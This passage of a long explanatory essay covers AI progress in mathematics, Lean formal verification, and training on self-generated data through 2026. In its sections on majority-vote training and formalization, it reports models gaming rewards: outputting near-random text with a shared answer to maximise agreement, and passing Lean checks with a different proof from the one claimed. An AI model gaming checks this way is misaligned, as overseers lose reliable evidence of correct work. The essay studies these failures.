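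Forecasters predicted almost none of this progress. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted the top score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. His forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 was more bullish than most. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were further off, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium problem.

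Todd had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, partly expecting that the ability to solve hard problems with known answers would not carry over so readily to finding new ideas. This expectation was reasonable in 2025, and many people now believe something similar about AI research, where models do well on benchmarks and less well on open-ended work.

### Where Lean came in

Lean can provide rewards during a model's training, guide the search for a proof, or check a finished proof. Only the first two uses could have helped the model find the proof.

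| Result | Lean in training | Lean during the search | Lean afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad silver, July 2024 | Yes | Yes, after every tactic | Same check |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Not disclosed | No | No, people graded the prose |
| Aletheia's four Erdős problems, early 2026 | Not disclosed | No, a language model checked the prose | No, AI grading and human experts |
| AlphaProof Nexus's nine Erdős problems, 2026 | Yes for AlphaProof, not disclosed for Gemini | Yes | Same check |
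| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Not disclosed | Apparently not | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Not disclosed | Apparently not | Yes |
| OpenAI's 372 problems, October 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | For 42% of them |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes, and the proof has no other published form |

The two "apparently not" entries are based on the reported order of events. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's account of the August results, in which the model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the results. For Navier–Stokes, *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports 88 hours of work on the problem followed by 17 hours of formal verification. Neither account rules out that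 agents tested a lemma in Lean along the way.

The October release is harder to classify. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports about a third. By either count, the model produced most of the results without a finished formal proof. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems, so outsiders can't tell what the model did with Lean in the other cases.

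The column on training matters most and has the most gaps. A model that writes its olympiad proofs in prose may have learned to reason carefully partly from training on millions of Lean proofs. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have good commercial reasons not to publish training details, and nobody can tell from the finished proofs whether this happened.

### From twenty work-years to thirty hours

Checking a formal proof was easy, but writing one was so laborious that few mathematicians tried. The standard example is the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. Thomas Hales, who proved it, says the 500,000-line formal version took about 20 work-years (Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

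Hales dates the change to the past year or so. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. used an AI system to formalize the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever it got stuck. In January 2026 Josef Urban reported 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, covering much of a standard textbook. In March Math Inc. formalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. In May a group at Meta announced that it had formalized large parts of 26 textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the result as riddled with errors.

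On September 4 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents had written 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, the subject of The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, had a £1 million grant to formalize the same theorem over five years. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model.

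Comparing 20 work-years with 11 days is better than comparing lines of code, because AI-written proofs are long-winded. Math Inc. later cut its sphere-packing proof from 500,000 lines to about 200,000, and Buzzard found that the Fermat code takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib. The time comparison still mixes human labour with the elapsed time of many agents working in parallel. Even so, the saving is very large and still growing. In November, Anthropic researchers reported that the same job now takes 30 hours.

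The first attempt at Fermat had failed. The agents made early progress, but then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating. According to The Next Web, they recovered because of a coordination platform called Prove2Me and better software for running the agents, with no change of model. The platform keeps a graph of theorem statements so that each agent can see what to attempt next, and it stores statements separately from proofs. This division of labour depends on Lean, because its kernel checks each proof and an agent can then use another agent's lemma without reading the proof.

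In early November the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, an argument spread over tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. The company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Formalization has become easy enough to change how mathematicians claim priority. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) compares a Lean proof to a time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before they can explain it properly. Buckmaster held back one result in September because the Lean verification had not finished.

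### Exact checking or general reasoning

The order of these events is evidence against exact checking being the main cause of progress. If Lean had been indispensable, models should have become good at formal proof before ordinary mathematics. But general models won olympiad gold with prose proofs in July 2025, before AI could formalize even a textbook theorem without help. Aletheia also solved its Erdős problems in prose, in early 2026. Reliable large-scale formalization came in late summer, at about the same time as the major results, and was largely used to confirm them.

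There are two counterpoints. First, information about training is missing. Second, AlphaProof Nexus, which searched in Lean, solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, while Aletheia solved 4 of 700. This suggests an advantage for Lean, but the comparison doesn't isolate Lean's effect because the two systems used different versions of Gemini and attempted different sets of problems.

Aletheia uses a language model in place of an exact verifier. One part of the agent writes a solution, a second looks for flaws and a third revises, until the second approves or the attempts run out. All three are language models working in prose. Feng and colleagues found that a model often notices mistakes in a finished solution that it missed while writing it, provided it does not see its earlier reasoning. On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia returned 29 solutions, which human graders scored at 98.3% on average.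 On doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, and somewhat more than 82% of those answers were correct.

So the noisy verifier became less reliable as the mathematics became harder, and longer arguments make this worse. If each step is correct with probability 99.9% and errors are independent, a 1,000-step argument has only a 37% chance of being free of errors. Exact checking prevents errors from accumulating this way, which is probably why the longest projects use it. Nobody could have refereed 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis, and without Lean, readers would have grouped Alpöge's note with the many failed claims that appear every year.

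"General reasoning" also relied on checking, since companies trained their reasoning models partly with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, the usual check is to compare the model's final answer with a known one. This takes little computation and doesn't require Lean, but it is approximate, because a model can reach the right number by a bad argument. Mathematics has an unusually large stock of problems with known answers, from school exercises to FrontierMath, and the skill that models acquired on them evidently extended to proofs.

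The most plausible explanation is therefore that approximate checks on known answers, together with larger and better general models, produced most of the progress up to mid-2026. Exact checking then made very long proofs possible and convinced everyone that they were correct. If so, the lack of exact checking in AI research weakens the comparison with mathematics less than it first appears. But AI research would then need its own large supply of problems with known answers, as well as arguments that a reader can check line by line, and an experiment that takes a month to run provides neither.

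Counterexamples are a minority of AI's results in mathematics. They account for 78 of OpenAI's 372 results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human ones over the past decade. These figures count against a popular objection, made by the mathematician Timothy Gowers in August, that AI's celebrated breakthroughs were counterexamples rather than proofs. Counterexamples are often easy to check once found, so if the objection were right, AI's record would have depended largely on easy verification.

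### Questions, theories and explanations

No verifier can determine whether a question is worth asking. Tao (2026) observes that anyone can generate open problems, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but that the vast majority would teach mathematicians nothing. Good problems are limited and AI is now using them up, a situation Tao compares to a shortage of drinking water beside an ocean. Even specialists misjudge which problems are good. Epoch AI tests models on a set of open problems, and its changelog, *Open problems*, records the removal of a hypergraph problem that, in hindsight, was not notable enough. Several models had solved it in March.

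The evidence on whether AI can build theories is mixed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems deeply creative, and recognized one of his favourite techniques in both. By contrast, Leech and colleagues describe the main contribution of the zeta function result as making two existing methods compatible, though they also note that four other papers in the release rely on the result. Another paper, which settles whether an algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other results from the same release. AI's theorems have thus begun to build on one another, which is part of building a theory. The other part is introducing concepts that people use elsewhere, as they did with Grigori Perelman's techniques after he proved the Poincaré conjecture.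 A few months is too short a time to tell whether that will happen with AI's work.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, discussed this unevenness in the Epoch AI interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. A jagged system can be far ahead of people on some tasks and behind them on others that look no harder. At the time, Litt considered an olympiad gold medal a good baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve, but that baseline is now badly out of date. The prediction of jaggedness is harder to assess because AI is scored on solving problems but not on inventing fruitful definitions. The lack of scores for inventing definitions is not evidence that AI is bad at it.

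Explanation has clearly fallen behind. Buzzard judged that the Fermat formalization follows the early literature faithfully and adds nothing. Part of Buzzard's grant is for a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and Buzzard doubts that Anthropic will write one. Five days after Alpöge's note, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof still had no complete human explanation. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis takes up the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. By that standard, the 32 problems in djbinder's count are only partly finished.

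Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who absorbed the ideas in OpenAI's papers would find many new uses for them, but adds that people could leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models. If models can use a proof that nobody has explained, slow human explanation need not delay further theorems.

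## Training on self-generated data, with and without a reliable verifier

AI research has far fewer problems with known answers to train on than mathematics had. A model could make up the difference by inventing problems and training on its own solutions. Whether this improves or damages the model depends mostly on the method for choosing which solutions to keep.

### Expert iteration and the purity of its data

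AlphaProof's training was a form of expert iteration. In its plainest version, the loop has four steps:

1. The model generates a number of attempts, often 32 or 64, at each problem in a set.
2. A verifier checks every attempt, and the loop discards those that fail.
3. The model trains on the attempts that passed, which makes similar ones more likely.
4. The loop starts again with the updated model, usually on the problems that are still unsolved.

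It isn't obvious why this should work, since the model trains only on what it could already write. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. The model's first answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that close for 60% of the matrices, but the candidate it rated most likely was that close for only 19%. The model often produced a correct answer but failed to select it, and a verifier can make that selection.

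An imperfect verifier picks out some wrong answers too. Suppose that the model solves a problem 1% of the time, so that 100,000 attempts contain 1,000 right answers and 99,000 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones keeps 1,000 right answers and 990 wrong ones, and half of the new training data is wrong. In general, if p is the solve rate, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the purity of the kept data is

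pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table gives the purity for t = 1.

| Solve rate p | f = 0 | f = 0.1% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 5% | 0.5% |

The same verifier can be almost perfect on easy problems and useless on the hardest ones, because right answers become rarer while the number of wrong ones stays about the same. Rejecting right answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. If the verifier accepts no wrong answers (f = 0) and only half of the right ones (t = 50%), everything the loop keeps is still right, but it needs twice as many attempts.

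The formula treats f as fixed, but training can raise it. When a wrong answer passes the verifier, it becomes training data, and the next version of the model gives that kind of answer more often. The verifier then misses a growing share of the model's mistakes.

### Provers that write their own conjectures

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) measured a success rate close to the one in the bottom row of the table. Their prover had already proved about 11% of a large collection of theorems in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. It then made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000, and 131 succeeded, or one in 19,000. The verifier was exact, so those 131 proofs were sound, but they were too few to improve the model noticeably. Expert iteration stalls in this way once a fixed set of problems contains only ones that the model solves easily or almost never solves.

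In STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), the model acts as both prover and conjecturer. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, its proof, and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related conjecture. For example, from the inequality 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it produced (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every positive whole number n. The prover then attempts each conjecture 32 times, and the conjecturer trains on those proved in one to eight of the attempts. As the prover improves, the old conjectures become too easy to qualify and harder ones replace them.

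Judging conjectures by solve rate alone would also reward pointless complications, so Dong and Ma added filters. The proof must use the supplied lemma, and the loop discards the 20% of conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to their statements. It also gives more weight to conjectures that resemble theorems still unproved. Some odd conjectures still get through, such as one stating that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, although the remainder is always 0. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) identifies two further weaknesses of STP. Its conjectures tend to cluster in a few topics, and its constantly changing training data can make training unstable.

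In the main run, which used Lean, the model wrote 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13% for the best earlier expert iteration. Many of the statements are false or lack an assumption, so the highest possible score is well below 100%. From a sample of 20 unproved statements, Dong and Ma estimate that between 39% and 69% of the collection is provable. The improvement on Putnam problems was small. The model solved eight of 644, compared with six for the best earlier system.

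Nobody yet knows how far such a loop can go. Most theory about self-play concerns opponents in a game, but a prover and a conjecturer cooperate. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) aims to analyse when this cooperation expands the set of theorems the prover can prove.

### Absolute Zero and the choice of difficulty

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a similar loop for computer programs, in which one model both proposes and solves the tasks. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. Each task hides one of these three items, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python then checks the answer, so nobody has to supply one in advance.

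The training loop in Absolute Zero began with one program, which returned its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model with seven billion parameters, improved from an average of 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematical ones. The "zero" refers only to the data supplied to the loop, since the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. The starting model also matters. Meta's Llama 3.1, a weaker model, gained 3.2 points from this loop and 4.5 from a comparable method that used mathematics problems collected by people.

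Both loops need tasks at the edge of the model's ability. If the solver succeeds 1% of the time, eight attempts at a task will all fail in 92% of cases, and the model learns nothing from them. It also learns nothing from tasks it always solves. STP uses a cut-off to address this, while Absolute Zero rewards its proposer with 1 minus the solve rate, or with nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. *KernelZero* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose loop writes GPU kernels, gives the highest reward for a solve rate of 50%.

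| Solve rate of the task | STP: conjecturer trains on it | Absolute Zero: reward | KernelZero: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | Yes | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 25% | Yes | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | No | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | No | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 100% | No | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's rule would be risky with a flawed verifier. Suppose a task is impossible but the verifier wrongly passes one attempt in ten. The task then looks hard but solvable and earns the proposer a reward of 0.9, so training would push the proposer towards tasks where the verifier makes mistakes. KernelZero's rule gives a reward of only 0.2 for such a task. It also keeps the solver near the conditions in the top row of the purity table, where a false accept rate of 1% does little damage.

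Zhao and colleagues avoided another source of error by excluding programs with random output, which they leave to future versions. Their system runs every proposed program twice and rejects it if the results differ. Most machine learning experiments would fail this test, because their results depend on random starting values and the order of the data.

### Model collapse and imperfect selection

Without any verifier, t and f are both 1 and the purity formula reduces to p. The model then trains on its own mistakes in the proportion it makes them. Models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models get worse, an effect that Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew attention to in 2023 and 2024 and called model collapse. Many people concluded that developers should keep all machine-written text out of training data.

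Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was too strong. In their eigenvalue experiment, a new model trained on 10 million unfiltered predictions did worse than the original model that made them, which had learned from only 200,000 examples. When a perfect verifier removed the wrong predictions, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers then weakened the verifier so that it passed a fixed share of the wrong predictions. Even when it passed about half of them, the new model roughly matched the original.

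They also proved a theorem about an idealized task with two possible labels and unlimited data. A model trained on the selected data becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's solve rate is above f / (t + f), and gets everything wrong if it is below. The purity formula gives 50% at this threshold, so in this setting right answers only need to outnumber wrong ones in the selected data. The threshold is this sharp because, with two labels, all wrong answers to a question are the same. In most real tasks wrong answers differ, so a minority of right answers may be enough.

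A third experiment used news summaries, which no program can mark as right or wrong. Llama 2 wrote the summaries, and Feng and colleagues kept those to which a model assigned the highest probability. Training on the summaries selected by Llama 2 produced a better model than the original. Selection by the newer Llama 3 worked about as well as random selection, even though Llama 3 wrote better summaries itself, so a stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier.

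### Majority vote as a reward

A model can also check its own answers by voting. It generates several answers to each problem, and the training loop treats the most common one as correct and rewards every attempt that agrees with it. This works when no single wrong answer is common. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of many wrong answers at most 5% of the time, the vote is nearly always right, and training can raise the model's accuracy from 40% towards 100%.

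A method called TTRL trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model this way. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), it raised the accuracy of the model's majority answer on the MATH-500 benchmark from 66.4% to 85.2%. Another method, R-Zero, also has the model write the problems, so people supply neither the questions nor the answers.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, followed such training for longer. At first, training on the vote among 32 answers per problem worked about as well as training on true answers, and accuracy on unseen competition problems roughly doubled. But on the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept improving the model. The collapsed model wrote a string of nearly random words followed by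 the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This received the maximum reward because the reward measured only agreement between answers.

Others have found the same pattern. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model reasoned correctly through a problem and then answered "0", which had become the answer likely to match the majority vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used long training runs to test rewards based on majority vote and rewards based on confidence. Only a model specialized in mathematics and trained with majority vote stayed stable.

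Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse considerably, as did taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model, which cannot drift towards agreement. They also tried stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. About 170 such problems, 1% of the training set, were enough to show when to stop, so a small amount of reliable checking can protect a much larger amount of unchecked training.

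*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single problem, a majority-vote reward drives the model towards its own most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. But Wilson and colleagues found that training with majority votes corrected some wrong majorities. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66, and 20 training steps fixed 13 of them, about three times as many as expected by chance. One of the 134 problems also appeared in the training data and two more closely resembled training problems, but leaving out all three made little difference. Their explanation is that each step combines many problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. A wrong label therefore has little effect unless the errors on many problems push the model in the same direction.

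To test this, they corrupted true labels in two ways and measured the cosine between the resulting model update and the correct one. The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they oppose each other. Random errors in up to 30% of the labels left the cosine at about 1. When the errors followed a rule, which marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, corrupting 20% of the labels reduced the cosine to 0.29, and corrupting 31% made it negative.

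If a verifier errs independently on 1% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, the purity formula implies that half of what it accepts is wrong on a problem with a solve rate of 1%. But Wilson and colleagues prove a result that implies the average update still points in the right direction and is 98% as large as with perfect labels. The errors of real verifiers are often not independent, however. A test suite that never tries an empty input passes every program that fails only on empty inputs, and a model can learn to make that mistake.

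Training on majority votes still worked less well than training on true answers. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems with voting and 84.5% with true labels, up from 74.7% before training. Wilson and colleagues also found that votes from a frozen model produce much less of the correct update than fresh votes do, whereas Shafayat and colleagues found the two about equally effective. The length of the runs may explain the disagreement, since frozen votes mainly prevent a collapse that takes more than 20 steps to occur. Both groups trained only Qwen models, which are known to improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, so voting may help other models less.

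### KernelZero

KernelZero applies the idea to writing GPU kernels, a real part of AI engineering. One model, the proposer, receives the names of two or three functions from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and writes a small program that combines them. A second model, the coder, rewrites this program as a faster GPU kernel. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer's program is both the problem and the means of checking the answer, because the kernel must give the same output as the program on random inputs.

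Before a program becomes a task, the system checks that it uses the required functions, runs without errors and produces no invalid numbers. The coder then makes five attempts to write an equivalent GPU kernel. A kernel counts as correct if its output matches the original program's to within about 1%, and the system times only correct kernels. Each correct kernel earns 1 point, plus up to 0.1 for speed if at least half of the attempts at that task are correct. Without this condition, the coder might learn to risk correctness for speed before it can reliably write working code. The two models take turns training, for 20 steps each per round, over four rounds.

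The table shows how often a single attempt in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for graphics processors, was correct on two levels of the benchmark KernelBench.

| Stage of training | Level 1, single operations | Level 2, combined operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original seven-billion-parameter model | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| After imitating a larger model's checked examples | 70.6% | 59.0% |
| After the loop, with the proposer frozen partway | 74.9% | 64.4% |
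| After the full loop | 75.8% | 69.6% |

Most of the improvement came before the loop started, from 42,000 correct examples that a larger model had written. The loop added 5 points on Level 1 and nearly 11 on Level 2. About half of the Level 2 gain depended on continuing to train the proposer, which is the best evidence here that new problems at the right difficulty help. The final model performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger general model from 2025.

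The coder learned to write correct code much more easily than fast code. Only 17.6% of single attempts on Level 1, and 2.4% on Level 2, were both correct and faster than PyTorch. Nvidia specialists wrote the GPU kernels PyTorch uses for these operations, and Ke and colleagues did not allow the coder to call them. With Triton, a language that handles more of the details automatically, the figures were 43.9% on Level 1 and 65.4% on Level 2.

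The loop used little computation. The running times that Ke and colleagues report add up to about 290 hours on A100 graphics processors. The batch sizes imply that the loop generated roughly 38,000 GPU kernels, so each took less than half a minute of processor time, including generation and model training.

### Which research tasks could feed such a loop

A task suits this kind of training if a program can generate many different problems and check each solution with little compute. The entries below are estimates, except those for theorems, short programs and GPU kernels.

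| Task | Source of new problems | Cost of one check |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems in Lean | Conjectures written by a model | Seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor |
| Reasoning about short programs | Programs written by a model | One run of the program |
| Writing GPU kernels | Combinations of library functions | Seconds on a graphics processor |
| Repairing research code | Bugs planted in working code | One run of the tests |
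| Improving a small training run | Changes to data, settings or architecture | Minutes to hours per run, and several runs |
| Improving a full pretraining run | Few, since each one is a major project | Weeks on thousands of chips |
| Choosing a research question | Easy to write down, but with no answer key | Months of work and a human judgement |

The supply of problems is not the main obstacle in the upper rows. KernelZero draws on 442 PyTorch functions, which can form about 14 million sets of three. But a large set of problems can still lack variety, as STP's crowded topics show, and a 50% solve rate doesn't indicate whether any engineer needs the GPU kernel in question.

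As each check takes longer, the compute needed for checking becomes the main constraint. Even with Lean, which checks proofs quickly, checking STP's proofs took twice as long as writing them until Dong and Ma penalized proofs that were slow to check. If each check were a one-hour training run on one graphics processor, a loop the size of KernelZero's would need 38,000 processor-hours instead of 290, which a large company could afford. A loop the size of STP's, with its 241 million attempts, would need about 27,000 processor-years.

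Noise further increases the compute needed to test an idea. Suppose that a change to a training method improves the result by one standard deviation of the variation between identical runs. A researcher then has to run each version eight times for the improvement to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for accepting a result. At this threshold, half of the ideas that bring such an improvement pass the test, as do about 2.3% of those that bring none. If one idea in a hundred is good, the purity formula implies that only 18% of the accepted ideas would be good.

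If Wilson and colleagues are right, a training loop could average out much of this random error over many ideas. It could not average out a bias that all the trials share. For example, some methods help small models but not large ones, and a loop that rewards success in small trials would train a model to look for such methods. An occasional large run could reveal this, much as Shafayat and colleagues could tell when to stop by using 170 problems with known answers. They could recheck those problems throughout training at almost no cost, whereas an AI company can afford only a few large runs a year.

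## What can go wrong when Lean accepts a proof

Under the purity formula, training data is perfect when f = 0, meaning that the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Lean comes close to this, but an accepted proof can still mislead people. The formal statement may differ from the theorem they had in mind, the file may compile without the proof kernel having checked the proof, or the kernel may have a bug. Only the last two are false accepts, because in the first case Lean has correctly checked a proof of the wrong statement.

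### Wrong statements

Kevin Buzzard explains how to read AI-written Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). One of the examples is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. With the variables renamed, it is:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the definition because a false statement can be well-formed, but Lean would reject any attempted proof of it.

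Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any AI-written Lean code, beginning with whether the formal statement matches the informal one and whether the code compiles. A Lean expert can usually answer the first question by reading a few lines, but those lines may depend on definitions that Mathlib lacks. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

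Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups is even harder to check. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter. They include those of the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions carefully, and he considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

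The proof is some evidence that the definitions in the theorem are correct. The theorem states that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had removed one of the sporadic groups from the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom Math could not have proved it. But a mistake that added extra groups to the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof does not rule out that kind of error.

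For about 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, or about one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem and so does not verify it. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

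Checking whether a proof millions of lines long compiles takes no mathematical skill, but few mathematicians could do it on their own computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard first put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because unknown code could in principle delete files. Buzzard's computer soon ran out of memory. The code compiled after Anthropic lent Buzzard a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

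### An audit of five benchmarks

Buzzard's examples don't show how common wrong statements are. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems that developers use to compare provers. The checks covered 10,318 problems in 13 versions of these collections, counting subsets and corrected copies separately, and produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 come with a mechanical certificate of an error, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

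About 70% of the findings concern arithmetic. Lean gives every operation a value, so 2/0 is 0, and in the natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark compares the numbers of the form a² + 1 with those of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, the second set is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and contains the first, {2, 5, 10, …}. In Lean's natural numbers, b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so all four give 5. The second set then lacks 2, so it no longer contains the first.

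A mistake in the formal statement can also make a problem trivial. One CombiBench problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period of every word. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and any conclusion can be proved from contradictory assumptions. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

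The total of 4,833 overstates the problem, because most of the findings are warnings about code that may be fine. On ProverBench, one of the five collections, a language model that read the surrounding code dismissed 35% of the warnings without dismissing any confirmed error. Half of the 398 certified findings are axioms in ProverBench, statements that Lean accepts without proof and that a prover could cite. The other 199 amount to about 2% of the problems examined.

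But 2% is a minimum, since these checks can't detect a well-formed statement that differs from the original problem. For example, an olympiad problem in miniF2F requires proving an inequality and finding when equality holds, but one formal version leaves out the second part. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models to find such differences on 92 labeled problems. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so people still had to read everything it flagged.

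Errors in formal statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified errors, on which two provers had scored zero, and corrected the statements by hand. One prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. On ProofNet, scores fell after statements that had been too weak were corrected. A suspiciously easy proof can also expose such an error. Harmonic's system Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of Erdős problem 124, and people noticed only afterwards that this version was weaker than what Erdős had intended.

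### A formal proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result both as a paper and as a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not confirm the proof in the paper. A model's formalization of a written proof is usually judged by whether Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains a mistake, the model can pass this test by finding a different proof.

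In one demonstration, a chatbot was asked to write a faulty proof in Lean, keeping the same argument. The proof claimed that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, which is true, but it factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot used the correct factorization and returned a valid Lean proof, which shows that the theorem is true but not that the original argument was sound.

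Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches between the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code. The simpler one concerns Lemma 8.6, which inverts a differential operator N on functions on a two-dimensional torus. According to the paper, a bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of a function F gives a bound on the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires a bound on the first m + 5 derivatives of F.

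The Lean proof requires an extra derivative of F because it uses faster decay than the sum over frequencies needs. For a wave of frequency k, taking m derivatives multiplies its size by up to |k|^m, and inverting N multiplies it by at most about |k|. A bound on m + 4 derivatives of F gives a factor of |k|^−(m+4), so the terms shrink like |k|^−3. In two dimensions the sum converges for any power below −2, so the paper's count works. The Lean proof uses a sum with |k|^−4 instead, which requires m + 5 derivatives.

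The second mismatch is larger. The paper bounds an integral involving the pressure by one quantity, while the Lean proof uses a substantially different argument and gets a bound that also involves a second quantity.

Neither mismatch puts the theorem in doubt, and Bastounis and colleagues themselves accept that the Lean code shows it to be correct. According to the description of the code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the formal result is that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. This is one of the alternatives in the official description of the prize problem. If the formal statement expresses that alternative correctly, the theorem is proved, whichever written argument the Lean proof resembles.

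The mismatches matter more to people who want to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas. Someone who cites Lemma 8.6 relies on a bound that the corresponding Lean theorem doesn't prove. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. But their worst-case result about arbitrary texts doesn't give an error rate for ordinary papers.

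### Ways around the proof kernel

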